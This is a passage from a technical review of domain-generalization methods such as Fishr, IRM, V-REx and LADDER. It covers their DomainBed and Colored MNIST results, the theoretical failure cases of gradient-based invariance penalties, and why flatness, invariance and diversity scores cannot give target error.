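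Neither argument bounds target error. The inconsistency score compares the source domains with one another, using risks and curvatures computed only from their data. A low score means that these risks and curvatures are similar across the source domains at the trained network. Extending this similarity to a target domain also requires assuming that the target differs from the sources in the ways they differ from each other.

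### Training with Fishr

On DomainBed, Ramé and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 by repeating these steps:

1. Take a batch of examples from each source domain and compute the average loss.
2. For each domain, compute the gradient of every example's loss with respect to the weights of the final classifier, and take the variance of these gradients.
3. Update a moving average of each domain's variance, $\bar v_e^t=\gamma\bar v_e^{t-1}+(1-\gamma)v_e^t$, where $t$ is the step number.
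4. If the warm-up is over, compute the Fishr penalty from the moving averages, multiply it by $\lambda$ and add it to the loss.
5. Update all the weights of the network to reduce the total loss.

During the warm-up, the network trains with ERM alone, which lets it learn useful features before the penalty begins. The default warm-up is 1,500 of the 5,000 steps, and the default $\gamma$ is 0.95. In the hyperparameter search, the warm-up ranges from 0 to 5,000 steps, $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99, and $\lambda$ from 10 to 10,000.

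The moving average matters because small batches give noisy estimates of the variance. With the reversed-colour domain of Colored MNIST as the target and models selected using test-domain data, it raised Fishr's accuracy from 34.0% to 58.9%. When Ramé and colleagues applied it to the risks in V-REx, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 59.9%. On this test, smoothing the estimates mattered more than the warm-up or the choice between gradient variances and risks.

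Ramé and colleagues' original reason for restricting the penalty to the final classifier was to save memory, because their hardware could not store separate gradients for every example and every weight of a ResNet-50. The penalty still affects the rest of the network, because the classifier's gradients depend on the features it receives. They also argue that early layers may need to adapt to each domain when the images look different. They could not test this with Fishr, but they did with IGA on Office-Home. IGA scored 56.9% when applied to all the weights and 67.2% when applied only to the classifier, compared with 66.4% for ERM.

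With these restrictions, Fishr needs only slightly more training time and memory than ERM. On PACS, where the classifier has 14,343 weights, it increased training time by 2.7% and memory use by 0.2%. On DomainNet, where the classifier has 706,905 weights, it increased training time by 6.5% and memory use by 7.0%. A full covariance matrix for that classifier would have about 500 billion entries. Fish takes about as long as ERM multiplied by the number of training domains, and IGA on all the weights takes slightly longer than Fish.

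### The methods compared on Colored MNIST

To compare penalties without tuning them separately, Ramé and colleagues took IRM's code for Colored MNIST and replaced only the penalty. They kept IRM's small three-layer network, its batches of 25,000 images and its hyperparameters, which came from a random search over 50 trials. The penalty's coefficient is low for the first 190 passes through the data and then jumps to about 91,000. The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs in per cent, with the colours reversed in the test domain:

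| Method | Training domains | Test domain | Grey test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Fishr, classifier only | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Fishr, all weights except the classifier | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 |

All the penalties greatly reduce the reliance on colour. In the Fishr runs, the gradient variances, risks and Hessians of the two training domains converged soon after the penalty coefficient jumped. Training accuracy fell as test accuracy rose, as expected if the network was switching from colour to shape. Fishr applied to all weights scored 4.0 points higher than V-REx and 5.6 higher than IRM, although the hyperparameters had been chosen for IRM. Individual runs typically varied by one or two points.

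The version of Fishr with the highest test accuracy, 73.8%, must have used colour in the opposite direction from the one that worked in training, because it did eight points better on the test domain than on the training domains. A network that ignored colour would have about the same accuracy in all three columns. Using colour this way helped only because the test domain reverses the colours. When Ramé and colleagues left out the subtraction of the mean gradient, the same version scored 71.5% in training and 69.1% on the test domain, and the apparent advantage disappeared. For the classifier-only version, leaving out the subtraction made no difference to test accuracy. Using the full covariance instead of the variances gave 69.1%, slightly below the 69.5% of the simpler penalty.

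A further experiment removed the label noise, so that shape predicted the label perfectly. On the test domain, ERM reached 91.8%, IRM only 82.2%, and Fishr on all weights 93.6%. V-REx and classifier-only Fishr both reached 95.3%. This tie fits the derivation, in which Fishr's penalty on the classifier is a weighted version of V-REx's penalty on risks. Whether the weighting helps may depend on how much the domains differ in which groups of examples the model gets wrong, and Colored MNIST, with two colours and two classes, has few such groups.

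## Where gradient-based invariance penalties fail

On Colored MNIST, all the penalties made networks rely much less on colour, but the penalty strength came from a search on that one task. The DomainBed results also cover real images, and they too depend on how the experimenter chooses the penalty strength.

### Fishr's results on DomainBed

Ramé and colleagues used test-domain selection for their main comparison, so labelled target images decided which of the 20 configurations counted. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the gradient-based penalties, V-REx, CORAL and ERM:

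| Method | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 | 97.8 | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 67.7 | 97.5 | 76.9 | 84.5 | 63.0 | 50.5 | 28.0 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 67.0 | 97.9 | 78.1 | 87.2 | 65.7 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 68.2 |
| AND-mask | 58.6 | 97.5 | 76.4 | 86.4 | 66.1 | 49.8 | 37.9 | 67.5 |
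| Fish | 61.8 | 97.9 | 77.8 | 85.8 | 66.0 | 50.8 | 43.4 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | 58.6 | 98.0 | 77.7 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 52.8 | 41.8 | 69.2 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 97.8 | 78.2 | 86.9 | 68.2 | 53.6 | 41.8 | 70.8 |

Fishr had the highest average of the 18 methods in the full comparison, and it was the only one to beat ERM on all five real datasets. Among the other penalties, IRM and V-REx scored more than 11 points below ERM on DomainNet, the largest dataset, and AND-mask scored below ERM on every real dataset.

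Most of Fishr's lead over ERM on DomainBed comes from one of the benchmark's 31 target domains. On the reversed-colour domain of Colored MNIST, Fishr scored 58.9% and ERM 28.7%, which accounts for about 1.4 of the 2.1 points between their average scores. Without Colored MNIST, Fishr averages 71.1%, CORAL 71.0% and ERM 70.5%.

That target domain is also where the choice of selection rule matters most, since both methods score only about 10% there with training-domain selection. The next table compares average accuracy under the two rules, over all seven datasets and over the five real ones:

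| Method | Seven datasets, test-domain | Seven datasets, training-domain | Five real datasets, test-domain | Five real datasets, training-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| IRM | 66.9 | 65.4 | 60.6 | 61.6 |
| V-REx | 68.2 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 61.9 |
| Fish | 69.1 | 67.1 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| CORAL | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 |
| Fishr | 70.8 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 64.0 |

Without target labels, Fishr's lead over ERM on the seven datasets falls from 2.1 points to 0.5, and Fishr drops behind CORAL. On the five real datasets, Fishr beats ERM by about 0.7 points with or without target labels. Labelled target data are therefore necessary for Fishr's large gain on Colored MNIST, but not for its small gain on real images.

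Accuracy still depends on how the model is selected, even with a better penalty. When Ramé and colleagues added IGA's comparison of mean gradients to Fishr, accuracy on reversed colours rose from 58.9% to 66.3% under test-domain selection but stayed at 10.1% under training-domain selection.

Besides the failure on Colored MNIST, they give two other reasons for using test-domain selection. Many models do equally well on source data but differently on the target, which they argue favours weak penalties. They also argue that a user could easily label some target examples before deploying a model.

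Labelling 100 images is enough to detect large differences in accuracy. With that many, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is five points, small enough to tell a model with 59% accuracy from one with 10%, but too large to detect the gains on real datasets, none of which exceeds two points.

Even the small gains depend somewhat on the range of penalty strengths searched. Ramé and colleagues repeated the benchmark with strengths of up to 100,000 instead of 10,000. Fishr's average barely changed, from 70.8% to 70.7%, but its score fell to 52.2% on Terra Incognita, below ERM's 53.0%, and rose to 87.5% on PACS.

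Fishr's 70.8% is not comparable with DiWA's 68.0%, because Fishr's average uses test-domain selection and includes Rotated MNIST, where every method scores about 98%. DiWA's average uses training-domain selection and covers only the five real datasets. Fishr averages 64.0% on those datasets under that rule, but a fair comparison would train it in DiWA's setup, where ERM alone reached 65.6%. Ramé and colleagues left weight averaging out of the Fishr tables because they regarded it as complementary, and because published averaging results used a different hyperparameter search and had no scores under test-domain selection.

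### When the spurious feature is still useful

Target labels matter because the best penalty strength depends on the target domain. Ramé and colleagues note that if the spurious correlations still hold in that domain, test-domain selection will yield a weak penalty and Fishr will behave like ERM.

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) gives a case simple enough to calculate, in which the label and both input features are $+1$ or $-1$. A stable feature $Z$ matches the label with probability $(1+c)/2$ in every domain. A spurious feature $S$ matches it with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ varies between domains. Li proves that logistic regression trained by ERM with weight decay follows $S$ alone once the average $\rho$ in training exceeds $c$.

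In one of Li's simulations, $c$ is 0.55 and the average training $\rho$ is 0.80, so $Z$ is right 77.5% of the time and $S$ 90%. The classifier follows $S$, and its error is 65% on a target domain with $\rho=-0.30$ and 15% on one with $\rho=0.70$. A classifier that used only $Z$ would have an error of 22.5% on both. A penalty that made the model ignore $S$ would therefore greatly reduce the error on the first target and raise it on the second, although the training data are the same.

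More examples from the same source domains would not help. Li considers a learner that picks whichever feature makes fewer errors on $n$ training examples. The learner picks $S$ with probability at least $1-e^{-n\Delta^2/8}$, where $\Delta$ is the average training $\rho$ minus $c$. For the simulated values, this probability is above 99% with 600 examples.

### Predictors that pass the test without being invariant

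Penalties can also fail when ignoring the spurious feature is the right goal. Two theoretical papers from 2021 examine IRM's limits. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski) studies IRM with too few training domains and with non-linear features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues) studies whether IRMv1, the practical penalty, enforces the invariance that IRM is meant to find.

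Li's two features are enough to construct a predictor that IRMv1 wrongly accepts. Let the predictor be $f=uZ+vS$, with squared error as the loss and $Z$ and $S$ independent given the label. The gradient that IRMv1 penalises in domain $e$ is

$$2\left(u^2+v^2+2uvc\rho_e-uc-v\rho_e\right)$$

The terms containing $\rho_e$ add up to $2v\rho_e(2uc-1)$. If the gradient is zero in two domains with different values of $\rho_e$, then $v(2uc-1)$ must be zero. There are two ways to achieve this:

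1. $v=0$, so the predictor ignores $S$. The rest of the equation then gives $u=c$, the best predictor based on $Z$ alone, or $u=0$.
2. $u=1/(2c)$. The rest of the equation gives $v^2=\frac12-\frac{1}{4c^2}$, which has non-zero solutions if $c$ is above about 0.71.

With $c=0.8$, the second case gives $u=0.625$ and $v=0.331$. This predictor uses the spurious feature, but its gradient is zero for every value of $\rho_e$, so adding training domains would not expose it.

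Now let $\rho$ be 0.8 and 0.6 in training and $-0.8$ on the target, the same agreement rates as the colours in Colored MNIST. The squared errors are:

| Predictor | Weight on $Z$ | Weight on $S$ | Mean training error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.594 | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.845 |
| Non-invariant, zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.268 | 0.765 |
| $Z$ alone, zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.800 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

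Both predictors in the lower rows have zero penalty, and the non-invariant one has the lower training error, so it has the lower objective however strong the penalty. This predictor is almost the same as the ERM predictor. The example concerns the predicted scores. If the sign of $f$ determined the class, all three predictors would follow $Z$ and make the same classification errors.

In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape agrees with the label for only 75% of images, so $c$ is 0.5 and the second case has no solution under squared error. IRM's success on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that it would work where the stable feature is more reliable.

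These penalties can also fail when there are too few training domains. Suppose one spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in domain A and 80% in domain B, and a second has these rates reversed. If the two features are independent given the label, their sum has the same relation to the label in both domains. A network that passes only this sum to its final classifier has equal risks, mean gradients and gradient variances in both domains, so the V-REx, IGA and Fishr penalties are zero when applied to the classifier. The network's training error is 15% if it guesses at random when the features disagree. A stable feature that is right 75% of the time has a 25% error, so the loss favours the spurious sum.

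Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general version for a linear model, in which IRM needs more training domains than spurious dimensions. For non-linear features, they showed that even many domains may not be enough. A flexible network can behave like the invariant predictor on almost all training inputs and like an ERM predictor on inputs far from the training data. The ERM-like behavior barely affects the penalty, which is computed only on training inputs.

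### Replies to these failures

Choosing better training domains can prevent some of these failures. In the example with two spurious features, adding a third domain in which both agree with the label 90% of the time would give their sum a different relation to the label, which the penalties would detect. Better domains do not help in the IRMv1 example, where the gradient is zero in every domain, but a different penalty, V-REx, does. It would penalise the non-invariant predictor because its squared errors differ between the two training domains (0.235 and 0.302), but not the predictor based on $Z$ alone, whose errors are equal.

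*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) instead adds a term that favours representations carrying less information. In both examples this favours the stable feature $Z$, which carries one bit. The sum of the two spurious features carries about 1.6 bits and the non-invariant IRMv1 predictor about 1.8. But a single spurious feature also carries one bit, so the extra term cannot distinguish it from $Z$. A term that is too strong can also remove useful stable information.

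### Penalties that remove a feature and penalties that shrink it

A penalty that detects a spurious feature may still leave the model partly reliant on it. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) uses the penalty's mathematical form to predict how much reliance remains. It applies Landau theory, which in physics describes how a property such as magnetisation appears or disappears near a critical temperature. The penalty strength corresponds to temperature, and the model's use of a feature to magnetisation.

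Their simplest model multiplies one feature by two weights, $w$ and $\theta$, as a network with two layers would. The product $\beta=w\theta$ is the feature's loading, meaning how strongly it affects the prediction. Apart from a constant, the training objective is

$$-a\,w\theta+\frac{m+\lambda_4\gamma}{2}(w\theta)^2+\frac{\mu+\lambda_2\gamma}{2}w^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\theta^2$$

Here $a$ is the feature's signal (its average product with the label), $m$ is the curvature of the ordinary loss, and $\mu$ is the weight decay. The sensitivity $\gamma$ measures how much the feature varies between domains. The coefficients $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ are the strengths of a quadratic penalty, which grows with $w^2$, and a quartic penalty, which grows with $w^2\theta^2$.

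Take a positive signal. At a minimum where neither weight is zero, both derivatives vanish:

$$\big(a-(m+\lambda_4\gamma)\beta\big)\theta=(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)w,\qquad \big(a-(m+\lambda_4\gamma)\beta\big)w=\mu\theta$$

Multiplying the two equations and dividing by $w\theta$ gives $\big(a-(m+\lambda_4\gamma)\beta\big)^2=\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)$, so the loading is

$$\beta=\frac{a-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}$$

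If the numerator is negative, the loading is zero. The quadratic penalty lowers the numerator until it reaches zero, but the quartic penalty only raises the denominator. With a signal of 0.5, weight decay of 0.1, and sensitivity and curvature of 1, the loadings are:

| Penalty strength | Quadratic penalty alone | Quartic penalty alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
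| 2.4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.04 |

The quadratic penalty removes the feature at a strength of 2.4. A quartic penalty of strength 9 reduces the loading to a tenth of its original value, and no finite strength makes it zero, because the signal term always outweighs the quartic penalty when the weights are small enough. If both weights are 0.1, the signal term depends on $w\theta=0.01$ and the quartic penalty on $(w\theta)^2=0.0001$.

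An experimenter also wants to keep the stable features. Suppose a stable feature has the same signal as the spurious one but a sensitivity of 0.1. The quadratic penalty removes it only at a strength of 24, so any strength between 2.4 and 24 removes the spurious feature and keeps the stable one. The stable feature's loading is 0.32 under a quadratic penalty of strength 2.4 and 0.21, about half its original value, under a quartic penalty of strength 9. The useful range depends on both signal and sensitivity, and an experimenter cannot tell from source data alone which of the varying features are spurious.

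Wang and colleagues sort existing methods by the lowest-order term each adds when the weights are near zero. IGA's term is quadratic because it squares differences between mean gradients, which are proportional to the weights. Fishr's term is quartic because it squares differences between gradient variances, which are proportional to $w^2$ since the gradient for the classifier weight $\theta$ is proportional to $w$. V-REx's term is also quartic if the domains have equal risks when the model ignores the feature. IRMv1 starts with a quartic term, but its higher-order terms can make the feature's loading rise and fall as the penalty grows. Fish's term has no fixed sign, so it can suppress one feature and amplify another, and training can become unstable above a certain penalty strength.

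The loading formula is exact only for the one-feature model. For other smooth objectives, it is an approximation near the point where the feature disappears. The Fishr analysis also leaves out the moving average and warm-up that Ramé and colleagues used on DomainBed.

### Tests of the Landau predictions

Wang and colleagues tested the predictions on artificial data, using two-weight models and small networks with one to three hidden layers. IGA and the other quadratic penalties removed the spurious feature at a finite strength, while Fishr and V-REx shrank it gradually. The strengths needed differed between networks.

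Their largest test used MNIST digits, with the same task of classifying digits as low or high and the same 25% label noise as Colored MNIST. The spurious feature was a bright patch in one corner. Its correlation with the label ranged from about 0.66 to 0.74 across four training domains and was $-0.70$ in the test domains. The network had two hidden layers of 390 units, and the results are means over five runs.

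They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random example of one class gets a higher score than a random example of the other. Chance is 0.5, and a perfect digit classifier would reach about 0.75 on these noisy labels. In the first two rows of the table all four training domains contain the same digit images, and in the others each domain has its own:

| Images and method | Penalty strength | Response to the patch, relative to ERM | AUC on clean digits | AUC on test domains |
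|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images, V-REx | $3\times10^4$ | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Same images, Fishr | $3\times10^7$ | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different images, V-REx | $10^3$ | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different images, Fishr | $10^6$ | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| Different images, Fishr | $10^7$ | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

ERM's AUC on the test domains was about 0.22 in both settings. When only the patch differed between domains, the penalties almost eliminated the network's response to the patch and kept the digit features. When the images differed too, a stronger Fishr penalty reduced that response further but also damaged digit recognition, and the test result did not improve. The second setting also had a quarter as many examples per domain, so the difference in images may not be the only cause.

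This supports the defenders' argument that the choice of training domains matters, but few real datasets contain identical images that differ only in a spurious feature. Wang and colleagues could also measure the response to the patch because they had added it. Someone whose data contains an unknown spurious feature would have to find a suitable strength without that measurement, and the strengths in the table span more than four orders of magnitude. The study includes no DomainBed experiments, so it does not show how well classifying penalties as quadratic or quartic predicts results for a ResNet-50 on photographs.

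### Comparisons on satellite and wildlife images

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, question the goal of invariance. They argue that even the relation between stable features and labels may vary between domains, so a single predictor may not suit all of them. Their method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each source domain on shared features. It uses unlabelled target images to estimate which source domains are closest in style to the target, and averages the classifiers' outputs, giving more weight to those from the closest domains.

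They compared it with ERM and IRM on FMoW, a set of satellite images with 62 types of land use, and iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs with 182 species classes. All methods used a pretrained ResNet-50 and five runs. ARM-CML is another method that uses unlabelled target images. The results are in per cent:

| Method | FMoW accuracy | FMoW accuracy in the worst region | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam macro F1 |
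|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| IRM | 46.7 | 29.1 | 34.6 | 6.2 |
| ARM-CML | 47.9 | 29.5 | 54.1 | 14.7 |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7 | 30.5 | 44.4 | 4.5 |
| LADDER | 50.2 | 31.5 | 61.7 | 11.6 |

IRM matched ERM's accuracy on FMoW but scored nearly eight points lower on iWildCam, although its results there varied by about ten points between runs. IRM was the only gradient-based penalty in the comparison, so these results provide no evidence about Fishr. LADDER and ARM-CML also had an advantage because they had access to unlabelled target images and, on iWildCam, to the identity of the camera that took each one.

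On FMoW, equal weights achieve most of LADDER's gain, so the gain comes mainly from its shared features and separate classifiers. On iWildCam, the style-based weights matter much more. LADDER's advantage there is smaller when measured by macro F1, which counts rare and common species equally.

### How many domains and examples are needed

Jiang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error in LADDER's estimate of the target classifier's weights. Leaving out constants, it has the form

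$$\sqrt{\frac{d_\beta+\log E}{n}}+(\text{error in the style estimates})+\left(\frac{K}{E}\right)^{1/d}$$

$E$ is the number of source domains, $K$ the number that LADDER averages, $n$ the number of examples in the smallest source domain, and $d_\beta$ the number of free classifier weights. The last term reflects how well the source domains cover the possible styles, which vary along $d$ dimensions. For fixed $K$, halving this term takes $2^d$ times as many source domains, which is twice as many for $d = 1$ and 32 times as many for $d = 5$. Adding examples to the existing domains does not reduce it.

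The bound applies to LADDER, not to gradient penalties, and it assumes that domains with similar styles have similar relations between features and labels. It is an upper bound, so fewer domains may be enough in practice.

Wang and colleagues show why invariance penalties also need many examples per domain. A stable feature has the same mean in every domain, but its sample means differ by chance, and a penalty on differences between means also penalizes these chance differences. In their artificial data, with a penalty strength of 100, such a penalty added 2.86 to a stable feature's baseline effective weight decay of 0.2 when each domain had 256 examples, but only 0.05 when each had 8,192. According to the loading formula, a stable feature would need a signal above 0.78 to survive with 256 examples per domain and above 0.22 with 8,192.

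## Why flatness, invariance and diversity scores do not give the size of the error

A network's flatness and its invariance penalty depend only on its weights and the source data, so each has the same value whatever the target domain. No such measure can equal the network's error on every target domain, because that error differs from one domain to another.

### One network, three errors

The ERM networks that Ramé and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST show how far apart these errors can be. The table gives means over ten runs:

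| Test images | Share with colour matching the label | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 90% and 80% | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| Grey digits | No colour | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| Reversed colours | 10% | 14.0% | 86.0% |

The weights are the same in every row, so any score that depends only on the weights and the source data is also the same. A high Fishr penalty would show that the variance of a network's gradients differs between the two training domains, but not whether to expect an error of 14%, 29% or 86%.

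Other errors are possible too. Accuracy on a mixture of images is the weighted mean of the accuracies on its parts, so a target domain with equal numbers of training-like and reversed images would give an accuracy of about 50%. Even knowing how informative the colours are is not enough to determine the error. Interpolating between the training and reversed domains gives an accuracy of about 53% for a domain where colour matches the label half the time. Colour carries no information about the label in that domain or on grey digits, but accuracy on grey digits is 18 points higher. This is because random colours still mislead the network, while only the shapes can affect its prediction when the digits are grey.

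Source data can give the target error if a researcher also knows enough about the target. Suppose they know that only the rate at which colour matches the label will change, and they know the new rate. They can measure accuracy separately on source images whose colour matches the label and on those whose colour does not, then average the two accuracies, weighted by the new proportions. But the new rate is a fact about the target domain, and the method would fail on grey digits, which belong to neither group.

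### What disagreement between networks measures

Diversity scores have an advantage over flatness and invariance penalties because they can use target inputs. In the decomposition of a weight average's error, variance and covariance depend only on the networks' predictions, so they can be estimated without labels, but measuring bias on the target domain requires labels because bias is the difference between the mean prediction and the correct answer.

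One set of members is not enough to estimate variance and covariance separately. Both terms refer to the mean prediction over all the networks that training could produce, and the available members may all deviate from that mean in the same direction, for instance because they share training data. Their disagreement gives only the difference between the two terms. For two members $f_1$ and $f_2$,

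$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f_1(x)-f_2(x))^2\right]=2\left(\mathrm{var}(x)-\mathrm{cov}(x)\right)$$

Apart from the distance term, this difference determines how much averaging lowers the expected squared error. A researcher with unlabelled target inputs can therefore estimate how much averaging will lower the error, but not how much error will remain.

The two invented cases from the discussion of averaging show why the remaining error can be large. Half the mean squared disagreement is 0.07 in case A and 0.005 in case B. The networks in case B agree much more closely, but the expected error of one network is 0.42, compared with 0.14 in case A. Similarly, 20 networks that classified the reversed digits by colour alone would hardly disagree but would have an error of about 90%.

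The same problem arises with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, use this version of the decomposition to explain why ensembles do better than single networks:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(y,f(x))\right]=\mathrm{CE}(y,\bar f(x))+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f(x),f(x))\right]$$

$\mathrm{CE}$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct class. $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The mean prediction $\bar f$ comes from averaging the networks' scores before converting them to probabilities. The label $y$ appears in the bias term but not in the variance term.

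Suppose half the networks give the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.5. Their mean prediction, taken as a normalized geometric mean, is 0.75. The variance term, which measures their disagreement, is 0.11 whichever class is correct, but the expected loss of a single network is 0.40 if the first class is correct and 1.50 if the second is.

The diversity ratio that Ramé and colleagues used to study DiWA accounts for mistakes that two networks share, but they needed target labels to count those mistakes. Some methods estimate error from disagreement without labels by assuming that the two are related, as the next section explains.

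### What a low invariance penalty implies

Fishr's inconsistency score is a maximum over pairs of training domains. For a pair $(A,T)$ that includes the target $T$, the score would contain the difference in risk $R_T(\theta^*)-R_A(\theta^*)$, so computing it would require the target risk, which is what the researcher wants to know.

A penalty near zero is also compatible with very different errors, even on source data. Take a task with two equally common classes:

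- A network that gives every correct label a probability of 1 has zero gradients. Its Fishr penalty is zero, and so is its error.
- A network whose features are all zero and which gives both classes a probability of 0.5 has an error of 50%. The gradient for its classifier's bias is 0.5 or −0.5, with the same variance in every domain, and the gradients for the classifier's other weights are zero. Its classifier-only Fishr penalty is therefore also zero.
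- On Colored MNIST, a network that uses only the digit's shape has a penalty of about zero and an error of 25%.

Source accuracy distinguishes these networks, so a low penalty is more informative when combined with source accuracy. The Fishr networks that Ramé and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST were about 70% accurate on the training domains, as well as on grey digits and on digits with reversed colours. Their source accuracy was a good estimate of their target accuracy, and their low penalty was a reason to expect this.

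That expectation would not extend to a different kind of shift. If the test digits had also been rotated by 60 degrees, the penalty could not have indicated any resulting mistakes, because neither training domain contained digits rotated this way.

### Sharpness as a way to rank models

A score that cannot give the error might still rank models correctly on a particular target. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for sharpness, the opposite of flatness.

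The simplest definitions of sharpness depend on how a network represents its function. Let $f(x)=v\,\mathrm{relu}(wx)$, with positive inputs whose mean square is 1, and let the correct answer be $x$. Both $w=v=1$ and $w=10$, $v=0.1$ give the correct answer for every such input. With squared error, the curvatures along the two weights sum to 4 for the first network and about 200 for the second. The second network therefore appears about 50 times sharper, although the two make identical predictions on every target distribution.

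Adaptive sharpness corrects for this by scaling each change to the size of the weight. In the example, it multiplies each curvature by the square of its weight, and the total is then 4 for both networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, mainly used a worst-case version:

$$S(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_j|\le\rho|\theta_j|}\hat{\mathcal{E}}(\theta+\delta)-\hat{\mathcal{E}}(\theta)\right]$$

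Here $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ is the loss on a batch of 256 training examples, and the expectation is over batches. In the image experiments described next, $\rho$ was 0.002, so each weight could change by up to 0.2% of its size. They also tried normalising each network's class scores, because multiplying all the scores by a constant can change the sharpness without changing any predicted class.

They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, and a weak one, that the models with the lowest sharpness generalise well. They measured correlation with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs.

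For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was near zero or negative. Without normalisation, it was negative on ImageNet and its shifted versions, so the flattest models tended to make the most errors. With normalisation, sharpness mainly separated networks trained with dropout or a similar technique from those trained without it. Within each group, networks with stronger weight decay did fairly consistently better on the shifted data, but sharpness did not reflect this.

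They then tested 72 CLIP models from Wortsman and colleagues' work on model soups, one pretrained and 71 fine-tuned on ImageNet with different hyperparameters. The sharper models consistently had lower error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, so choosing the flattest model would have been a poor strategy for these targets.

Learning rate probably explains this result. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate changes CLIP's original features less, and those features handle the shifted images better. A low learning rate also tends to leave the network at a sharper minimum. Sharpness would then reflect the learning rate and not cause the accuracy. The result does not show that making a particular network flatter would raise its error.

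The third set of models was 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on the same sentence-comparison task with the same hyperparameters but different random seeds. All had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but their error rates ranged from about 45% to 95% on one part of HANS, a test set that exposes shortcuts in this task. The correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04 on any of the test sets examined, so sharpness was almost useless for choosing among these copies.

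Andriushchenko and colleagues also looked for conditions in which sharpness would predict error. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and kept the models with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentations, sharpness was strongly correlated with ordinary test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was only 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for the other. The relation was even less clear on corrupted images.

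They suggest that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. In a simple model that multiplies pairs of weights to get coefficients $\beta_i$, one form of average sharpness equals $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and the worst-case sharpness equals $\max_i|\beta_i|$. The coefficients $(3,0,0)$ are flatter than $(1.2,1.2,1.2)$ by the average measure, 3 against 3.6, but sharper by the worst-case measure, 3 against 1.2. The average measure suits tasks where only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure suits tasks where many do. Even with a suitable measure, the correlation in their experiment with this model was only about 0.8.

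### Bounds that include sharpness

Two papers from 2024 defend a link between flatness and target error with mathematical upper bounds. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, divide all possible labelled examples into $K$ cells. Within a cell, the loss of any example differs from that of a training example by at most $\epsilon$. If the loss never exceeds $M$ and there are $n$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

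$$\mathcal{E}_T(\theta)\le\hat{\mathcal{E}}_S(\theta)+M\,d+2\epsilon+3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

The distance $d$ is the sum over all cells of the difference between the share of source examples and the share of target examples in the cell. In the theorem, each example includes its label, so computing $d$ requires labelled target data.

Sharpness enters through $\epsilon$. Zou and colleagues prove that low sharpness keeps $\epsilon$ small in one-hidden-layer networks whose first-layer weights are random and where training changes only the output weights. They also assume that the loss is smooth within each cell and that the training example with the highest loss in a cell lies close to a point where the loss is lowest. They prove related results for ridge regression and a simple two-layer network, but acknowledge that there is still no theorem for general networks.

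The bound can also be too loose to give a useful number. In a synthetic experiment, Zou and colleagues used 500 training examples and set $K$ to 1,000. With those values, and with $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term of the theorem is about 5, although the error cannot exceed 1. Bringing this term below 0.1 would take about 1.25 million training examples. The bound may still identify factors that affect error, and in the same experiment it was tighter than an older bound that grows with the size of the model.

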